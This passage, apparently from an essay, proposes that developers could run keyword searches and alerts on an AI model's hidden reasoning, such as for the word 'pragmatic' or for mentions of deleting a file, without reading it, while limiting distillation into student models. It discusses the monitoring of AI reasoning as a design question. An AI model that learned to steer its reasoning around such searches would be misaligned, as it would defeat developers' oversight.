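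Companies could also let developers search the hidden reasoning without reading it. The Claude Code user who interrupted Claude whenever it wrote "pragmatic" only needed to know that the word had appeared. Anthropic's servers could check for it and reply yes or no. A developer could also ask for an alert if the reasoning mentions deleting a file or being unable to open a document. Thousands of such replies would teach a student model almost nothing. Searches would be less useful for diagnosing a new kind of failure, because a developer has to know in advance what to search for.
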